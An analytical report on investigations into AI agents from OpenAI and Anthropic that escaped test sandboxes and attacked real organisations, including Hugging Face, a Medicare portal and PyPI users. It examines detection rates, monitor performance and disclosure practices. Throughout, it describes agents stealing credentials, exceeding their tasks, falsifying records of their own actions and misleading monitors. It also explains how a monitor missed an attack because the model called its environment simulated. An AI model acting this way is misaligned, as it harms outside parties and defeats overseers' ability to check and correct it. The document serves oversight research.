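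Like capture–recapture, this check can fail when both searches miss the same cases. The investigators sampled messages from one board, and the transcripts they had were selected mainly by that board's name. An agent that took part without using the board could be missing from both records, and comparing them would not reveal it. METR found agents communicating elsewhere, though it believes those messages were a small minority of the relevant ones.

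#### Redactions

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning and withheld some figures to protect its intellectual property. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

This right affects what readers can check more than it affects what METR concluded. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its claims. It took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

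#### An analyst of the same kind

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that models process), so the investigators could read only selected parts. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for most of the analysis. They could not question the other model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

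METR caught several errors by the analysing agents. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had written a harmless-sounding description for a malicious change to a Hugging Face repository, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no instance of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but is not confident that it would have noticed.

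These problems are worse for negative findings than for positive ones. If the model flags that an agent stole a password, an investigator can open the transcript and check, but confirming a finding of nothing would require repeating the search.

An imperfect search is more likely to miss a behaviour entirely if the behaviour is rare. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents tried to hide from humans, as opposed to automated checks. Suppose that 13 of the 1,300 transcripts contained a serious attempt and that the search had an independent 50% chance of recognising each one. It would miss all 13 only about once in 8,000 searches, but if there were only one attempt, it would miss it half the time. The chances would not be independent if GPT-5.6 Sol consistently failed to recognise a certain kind of deception, and it could then miss all 13 as easily as one. METR acknowledges that its scans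 could have missed much stronger examples if these occurred only a few times.

Some of METR's other findings rest on small samples. It saw no agent conclude that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task, but it looked for this in only 10 to 30 transcripts. If it checked 30, the true rate could still be as high as about 10% at 95% confidence, and if it checked 10, as high as about 26%. METR's broader conclusion that agents often knew they were exceeding their instructions is better supported, because it rests on examples METR found.

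### When the records themselves are unreliable

Some agents falsified parts of the records of their own actions. METR identified at least 96 affected transcripts and expects the true number to be somewhat higher. An earlier search for deception missed these falsifications. The investigators came across some in follow-up work and then designed a search specifically for them, but it still missed several cases they already knew about.

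False records lower the sensitivity of every search that relies on them. A search with 90% coverage that recognises 80% of the failures it covers has a sensitivity of 72% only if all the records are accurate. If 7% of them are false at random, the sensitivity drops to 67%.

But agents have more reason to falsify records that would reveal a failure. If they falsified half of those records, sensitivity would be 36%, even if the falsified records were a tiny share of the total. Reading the same records more carefully could not raise sensitivity above 45%. To claim that no failure occurred, investigators therefore need to know what share of failures have falsified records, which METR's 7% does not measure.

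METR gives good reasons to think the effect was small here. All the falsifications it found were obvious, small-scale tests, and the agents' written reasoning was about misleading the scoring program, not people. METR also argues that agents could hardly have gone from such tests to erasing all trace of their actions without leaving intermediate cases. This argument is fairly strong for a technique that many agents developed together on a board the investigators could read, but it would be weaker for a single agent working alone.

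There is a similar doubt about the message board. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR saw agents try to delete messages but saw none succeed, and it considers it unlikely that they changed the copy much. But METR did not have the transcripts from the days when deletion would have been easiest.

OpenAI and METR also describe the tampering differently. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. Both could be right if the monitors use a different log from the one METR received. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the agreement did not cover checking it. The difference matters because OpenAI's confidence in its new monitors depends partly on the agents being unable to alter what the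 monitors read.

Records held by another organisation are especially valuable because an agent would have to falsify both organisations' records consistently to hide its actions. The stolen credentials that appeared in both OpenAI's and Hugging Face's investigations were evidence of this kind.

### What OpenAI's later statements covered

On 28 July, a week after disclosing its role in the attack, OpenAI (2026) stated that it had "not identified any other activity at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face incident. This statement covered only what OpenAI had found so far, and only incidents comparable to one in which agents had compromised a whole platform. In the same update, OpenAI disclosed that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other evaluations.

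On 31 July, two people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI had found further escapes. One of them said that these were limited and that none of the agents was thought to have left OpenAI's network (Insurance Journal, 2026). OpenAI did not make that claim itself. Reuters could not establish how many escapes there were or when they took place.

OpenAI's technical report later described agents using exposed credentials on 26 May to create a repository on Hugging Face. The source's claim was wrong if this was one of the escapes the source had in mind, but it may have been correct if the source meant other cases. A negative claim that does not identify its cases deserves little weight because it is very hard to refute.

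Investigators also found earlier signs of trouble as their work continued. OpenAI's first announcement was about the July evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said at a security conference in August that it had traced the trouble to a model it began testing on 7 May. The technical report, published three weeks later, lists a file that agents wrote to the package server on 20 April. OpenAI calls this the earliest confirmed case in 2026, which does not rule out an earlier one.

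#### Incidents that others reported first

In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki and used it to communicate. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed this only after the story appeared. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but as Fortune describes it, the denial does not mention executives.

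OpenAI explained that it considered the wiki incident similar to examples of misalignment it had already published. In a statement that Engadget reproduces in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company adds that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting behaviour that does not look like a traditional security incident. It promised to publish a framework.

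Two days after its story on the wiki, Fortune (2026) reported that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, had found more websites where agents had posted messages or shared data without permission. The agents appeared to be OpenAI's, but the researchers could not check the company's logs.

None of this clearly contradicts the 28 July statement, because nothing reported about these websites suggests an attack as serious as the one on Hugging Face. But anyone who took the statement to mean that agents had done nothing else outside OpenAI would have been badly misled.

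Outsiders also cannot tell whether a case is missing because OpenAI had not found it or because OpenAI had not published it. For readers, the sensitivity of a developer's list is the chance that the developer finds a failure multiplied by the chance that it then publishes it. If a reader starts with even odds and the developer finds 90% of failures, an empty list raises the probability that no failure occurred to 91% when the developer publishes everything it finds, but only to 65% when it publishes half.

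#### The Medicare breach and the 19 cases

In a more serious case, the Australian government learned in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The breach took place before OpenAI's statement of 28 July. It would make that statement false only if OpenAI had already identified the breach by then and the breach was comparable to the Hugging Face attack. It is doubtful that the two were comparable if the breach's effects were minor, though people could reasonably disagree about how severe it is for an agent to enter a government health system. Either way, the delay shows why a severity threshold is a poor basis for deciding whom to tell, since the Australian government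 had an interest in knowing about the breach however it compared with the Hugging Face attack.

Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by the 16th, most from May or June. The list therefore grew mainly because of more searching and disclosure, not because of many new failures in the autumn. In July, most of these cases were still missing from the public record for May and June.

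### Was the investigation adequate?

OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to help check its main findings, and reviewed millions of past runs. It also gave outside researchers more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and published a timeline of events that includes its own mistakes. METR praised OpenAI's openness and hopes other developers will follow its example.

Critics have focused on what happened before the attack and what remains unpublished. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Reuters he was concerned by signs that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, which conducted its own review because of this incident, had been watching its agents. His concern is correct for the OpenAI monitors that read agents' reasoning, but the company's security tools did raise an alert in June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish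 reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, drew attention to what OpenAI had still not disclosed in August.

The investigation was probably adequate for reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face. Two teams studied the attack and could compare several kinds of records, and METR measured how much of the activity it had seen. The search for other incidents had much less outside scrutiny, because METR's agreement excluded it. Nobody has published an estimate of how likely that search was to detect an incident, and outsiders repeatedly reported cases before OpenAI did.

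Even a complete account of the past would not show that the new sandboxes will contain the agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that failed in July, so its new plans allow for the possible failure of any single barrier.

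## How Anthropic's searches for past incidents were made and corrected

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether Claude had ever reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. It found three incidents within a day or so and published them on 30 July. It later corrected this account because the search had left out relevant transcripts and Anthropic had relied too much on the models' own explanations of what they did.

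### The July review

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs "where Claude could have obtained internet access" and found six in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a simulated target and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Irregular, an outside company, had built the exercises. The machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

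In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. It had trouble with its simulated target, searched beyond it, and found a real company with the same name as the fictional one. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In a separate incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One was a security company's scanner, which leaked credentials, and the model used them to get further into that company's systems. In the remaining incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application with well-known techniques.

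In its July statement, Anthropic reported what it had found and did not rule out other incidents. But its description of the 141,006 runs suggested that it had searched everywhere an incident could have happened, which turned out to be wrong.

### Why six in 141,006 is not a failure rate

Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one per 23,500 runs, but the risk in runs with an open connection may be much higher. Most of the runs may not have had one, and without one an agent can't get out that way. If 1,000 runs had an open connection, the chance of a break-in in those runs was 0.6%, and if only 100 did, it was 6%. The overall rate is the same in both cases, but the risk in the next environment that somebody leaves open is ten times greater in the second.

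A test by the UK AI Security Institute has a much clearer denominator, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 10% to 36%. The figure does not carry over directly to the July incidents, because unsanctioned actions are a broader category than break-ins and the test involved one model with its cyber safeguards switched off. Still, 21% is about 5,000 times as high as one in 23,500.

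The rate also depends on the model. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks these rates are probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models also took such actions only when they correctly treated the situation as in some way fake.

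Even a run with an open connection may not test the boundary. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model worked on its intended target for about 1,800 actions before it found the real company. If it had found the flag sooner, it would probably have stopped, and the run would have counted as clean despite the open connection. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that every exercise is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when a task is impossible.

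#### Runs with a common cause

The six runs are not independent events either. If they were, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average number of such runs in a review of this size would be 2.2 to 13.1. But four of them attacked the same company in the same exercise, so it is more reasonable to count three incidents, which gives an interval of 0.6 to 8.8. All three incidents also depended on the misunderstanding with Irregular. If they are counted as one event, the interval is 0.03 to 5.6.

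The number of environments matters more than the number of runs for predicting whether the next partner's environment will be open. Suppose Anthropic had used ten partners' environments and found one open. The observed rate would be 10%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. A hundred thousand more runs in the same ten environments would hardly narrow this range.

### How the fourth incident surfaced

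In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its July search had missed. These runs had also had internet access. Anthropic scanned them and found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it the same network address as another machine. The exercise was now impossible, so the model tried to abort it, but an error in Anthropic's test software prevented this, and it tried to give up seven more times. It also looked for other ways to reach the target, and eventually left the test environment by the same route that the research model later used. It gained administrator access to an outside organisation's machine, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information. In July, Anthropic had dated the earliest incidents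 to April, so this route had been available months before any incident it then knew about.

Anthropic missed this incident in July because the transcript was not among the 141,006 it scanned, so reading those more carefully would not have helped. Anthropic says it used an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. That was a reasonable choice for warning the affected organisations, but it made the review weak evidence that no other incidents had occurred.

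The July search found three of the four incidents now known, or 75%. If the four are treated as a random sample of all incidents, the search's true sensitivity could have been as low as 25%, at 95% confidence. Nothing published since suggests that Anthropic misread any transcript it scanned in July. But Anthropic also used Claude to check the later material, so both searches may have missed the same kinds of incident.

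Anthropic found the gap because it was preparing for an outside investigation. Its agreement with METR runs for an initial eight weeks, which the two can extend. The agreement lets METR read transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred, and it lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR. This access is broader than what OpenAI gave METR, and it allows METR to test whether Anthropic selected the right transcripts as well as whether it read them correctly.

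### What Anthropic claimed about its own sandboxes

On 31 August, Anthropic separately reported that it had used automated monitors to search transcripts from recent internal evaluations of models it had not yet released. Where a model had run inside Anthropic's own sandbox tooling, the company found "no examples of it breaking the sandbox boundary" to reach off-limits outside resources. It found that models had used several misconfigurations, but says that none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

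This claim covers a different kind of failure from the four known incidents. Anthropic counts a case as an escape when a model exploits a flaw in the sandbox, and counts misconfigurations separately. The four incidents happened in a partner's environment through a connection that was already open, so they could not have contradicted the claim. Both of Anthropic's statements would still be true if a model had crossed the boundary by finding an open connection and loading a harmless web page.

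The misconfigurations make the claim somewhat more credible because they show that the monitors could detect at least some problems. They also give reason to expect more containment failures, since the same mistake caused the known incidents. Anthropic has moved its high-risk cybersecurity sandboxes to stronger isolation and is having unreleased models try to escape from its systems, which should test containment more directly than ordinary runs do.

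In the same post, Anthropic acknowledged that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only after the runs had finished. This could explain why routine checks did not catch the incidents between January and July. A random 10% sample of transcripts would have had only a 52% chance of including at least one of the seven runs, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise the incident.

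### The September search

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. The wider search included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and many non-cybersecurity evaluations, training environments and logs from helper agents. This greatly reduced the risk of repeating the July mistake, because Anthropic no longer had to decide in advance which runs might have had internet access.

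The search had two stages. The first looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again, and Anthropic reported on 9 September that it found no others as severe.

A containment failure that left no sign of internet access would not have reached the second stage. For example, an agent that broke into another of the developer's systems might have left only private network addresses in its transcript. This kind of failure is realistic, since OpenAI's agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure as well as Hugging Face. The September result is therefore much better evidence about break-ins over the internet than about break-ins inside the company.

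The second stage had to avoid false alarms as well as misses. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have had to check 9,200 harmless ones. A stricter threshold would reduce that work but could also discard real incidents, especially when the harmful part is a small share of a long transcript. The known incidents each took 10 to 34 hours of active work.

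The size of the search has little to do with how often containment fails. July's count was six runs in 141,006, or one in 23,500, and the later count was seven in 481 million, or one in 69 million. The apparent rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000 only because Anthropic added transcripts from many runs that may never have had a way out of containment.

### How many incidents the search could have missed

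One way to estimate the search's sensitivity is to treat the four known incidents as planted cases. If the search finds each incident independently with probability s, it finds all four with probability s^4, so the 95% lower bound is:

s = 0.05^(1/4), or about 47%.

Suppose the material contained N severe incidents. On average, the search would find N × s of them. Since it found four, N is about 4/s, and the expected number missed is

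4/s − 4 = 4(1 − s)/s.

If incidents occur independently, the number missed follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that none was missed is e^(−4(1 − s)/s). The table gives this chance for several values of the sensitivity s. It also gives the number of planted incidents a search would have to find, without missing any, to demonstrate each sensitivity at 95% confidence.

| Sensitivity | Expected number missed | Chance that none was missed | Planted incidents needed |
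|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 4.5 | 1% | 4 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 37% | 14 |
| 90% | 0.44 | 64% | 29 |
| 95% | 0.21 | 81% | 59 |
| 98.7% | 0.05 | 95% | about 235 |

The 4.5 in the first row assumes the lowest sensitivity consistent with finding all four incidents. The true sensitivity is probably higher, so 4.5 is not a forecast. If every sensitivity between zero and one was equally likely beforehand, the expected number missed averages exactly one. Either way, finding four out of four is far from showing that there were no others.

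#### Why the real uncertainty is larger

These figures hold only if the four incidents were a fair test of the search, and they were not. Anthropic knew about all four before the September search, so it could design the search with them in mind. If an early version had missed one, Anthropic would presumably have noticed and fixed the search. The search might then have found all four even if it was poor at recognising unfamiliar incidents, in which case 47% would not be a valid lower bound.

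One of the four incidents was also unusually easy to find because it consisted of four runs. A search that detects half of such runs has a 94% chance of finding at least one of those four runs. Allowing for this lowers the bound on sensitivity per run from 47% to about 39%.

The calculation also doesn't measure coverage, because Anthropic knew where the four incidents were and could make sure to include them. If the search recognised 95% of the incidents it read but covered only 90% of the relevant transcripts, its overall sensitivity would be 85.5%. The expected number of missed incidents would rise from 0.21 to 0.68, and the chance that none was missed would drop from 81% to 51%. Incomplete coverage is a realistic concern, because it had hidden the fourth incident.

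Collecting 235 incidents to plant might not be difficult. If Anthropic ran its simulated exercise 150 times with each model, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 together produced about 220 transcripts with severely harmful actions, and five other models produced additional ones. Anthropic could plant these transcripts in its logs and count how many the search finds. But it designed the exercise to resemble incidents it already knew about, so even finding every transcript would mainly show that the search can find incidents like those.

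### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents from July. None of these monitors had been running on the evaluations involved, so the results are hypothetical.

| Monitor | Opus 4.7 incident | Mythos 5 incident | Research model incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| New monitors that block escapes | Caught | Caught | Caught |
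| Classifiers that block cyberattacks | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude Code's check on risky actions | Denied 55% of actions | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 7% of actions |
| Monitor that reads records afterwards | Flagged about 50% of actions in the attack | Flagged about 1% of actions | Caught, but only because the model described the harm |

The results in the first two rows are less impressive than they look. Anthropic built the new blocking monitors after the incidents, specifically to detect sandbox escapes, so it is unsurprising that they detect these. The cyberattack classifiers responded within the first 7,000 tokens, before any of the models had reached the internet, because the instructions described an offensive exercise. They would stop most legitimate cybersecurity evaluations for the same reason, so Anthropic does not use them there. However, they also flagged more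 than 40% of the turns in each incident when they saw only the model's actions.

The monitor that reads records afterwards is the most relevant here because its job is similar to searching old transcripts. It would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying of the four. The model repeatedly wrote that its environment was a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions, up from about 1%.

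In Anthropic's earlier tests, monitors had done better when they could read the model's written reasoning. But if a model reasons its way to a false conclusion, its written reasoning will contain that conclusion, and a monitor that relies on the reasoning will make the same mistake. Having the monitor read each transcript both with and without the reasoning would reduce this risk but roughly double the work.

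By contrast, the monitor caught the research model's incident because the model realised that it had harmed a real system and said so. The monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had never noticed the harm. Some incidents are therefore easier to find than others, and the known ones are likely to be the easier ones. The September search found the Mythos 5 incident again, but it may be worse at finding a similar incident that nobody has pointed out.

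### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that the real systems they attacked were part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew this explanation, concluding that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote.

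The main evidence came from replaying the transcripts from chosen points with altered information. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing its malicious package, adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without these signs. It reliably gave up on its original route only when told unambiguously, in an inserted message, that the system was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

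Anthropic also corrected its view of the research model. In July, it had been somewhat encouraged that this model, the newest of the three, stopped once it realised that its target was real. In replays from the same point, the model backed off only about 5.5% of the time, so the original stop was probably due to chance. Stopping in one run out of one rules out only stopping rates below 5%, at 95% confidence, so the July observation was never good evidence that newer models would stop.

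These corrections matter more for the claim about future runs than for the count of past incidents. If a false belief about the environment had been the only cause, accurate instructions and a closed connection would probably prevent a repeat. But if models sometimes carry on despite signs that they are causing real harm, the next overlooked opening is also dangerous. Anthropic still maintains, correctly, that the four incidents would not have happened in sealed environments, but a claim about future runs then depends almost entirely on keeping every environment sealed.

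### The October disclosures

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and were "significantly less severe" than the earlier incidents.

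At least some of these are containment failures in the broad sense, because a tool's limits are a boundary the operator means to enforce. They do not contradict the September claim, because Anthropic places them below its severity threshold.

It is unclear whether the October cases were among the 481 million transcripts. The Ukrainian news article *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic found them during a review that began in July. Some of the cases could have come from the many non-cybersecurity evaluations in the September material. But others came from internal use of Claude, which Anthropic had not listed among the main sources.

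If the milder October cases were in the September material, the search may have flagged them and Anthropic may have judged them too mild to mention, or the search may have missed them, which would be a failure of sensitivity. If they were not in the material, coverage was still incomplete for this kind of behaviour. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how many of the October cases the September search covered and how many of those it flagged. If Anthropic found the October cases independently of that search, these figures would be a better test of it than the four known incidents.

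Anthropic itself judges whether a case is severe enough to meet the September threshold. In the July incidents, Claude entered systems using weak passwords and other basic techniques. Exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server does not sound very different. The consequences may have been much smaller, but outsiders cannot easily check this because Anthropic withheld details to protect the organisations involved. That is a good reason to withhold them from the public, but not from an independent investigator.

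In one of the cases, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a killing. Fortune reports that this happened in July, about two months before Anthropic detected and reported it. A model that is allowed to use the internet can do something like this without contacting any forbidden address, so reviewers cannot tell it from ordinary work by searching for signs of internet access. They have to understand what the model was allowed to do on each site.

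Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can control its agents. This should reduce the risk of containment failures. It should also make future searches of those evaluations easier, because any contact with an outside server will be a containment failure and searchers won't have to judge whether the model had permission.
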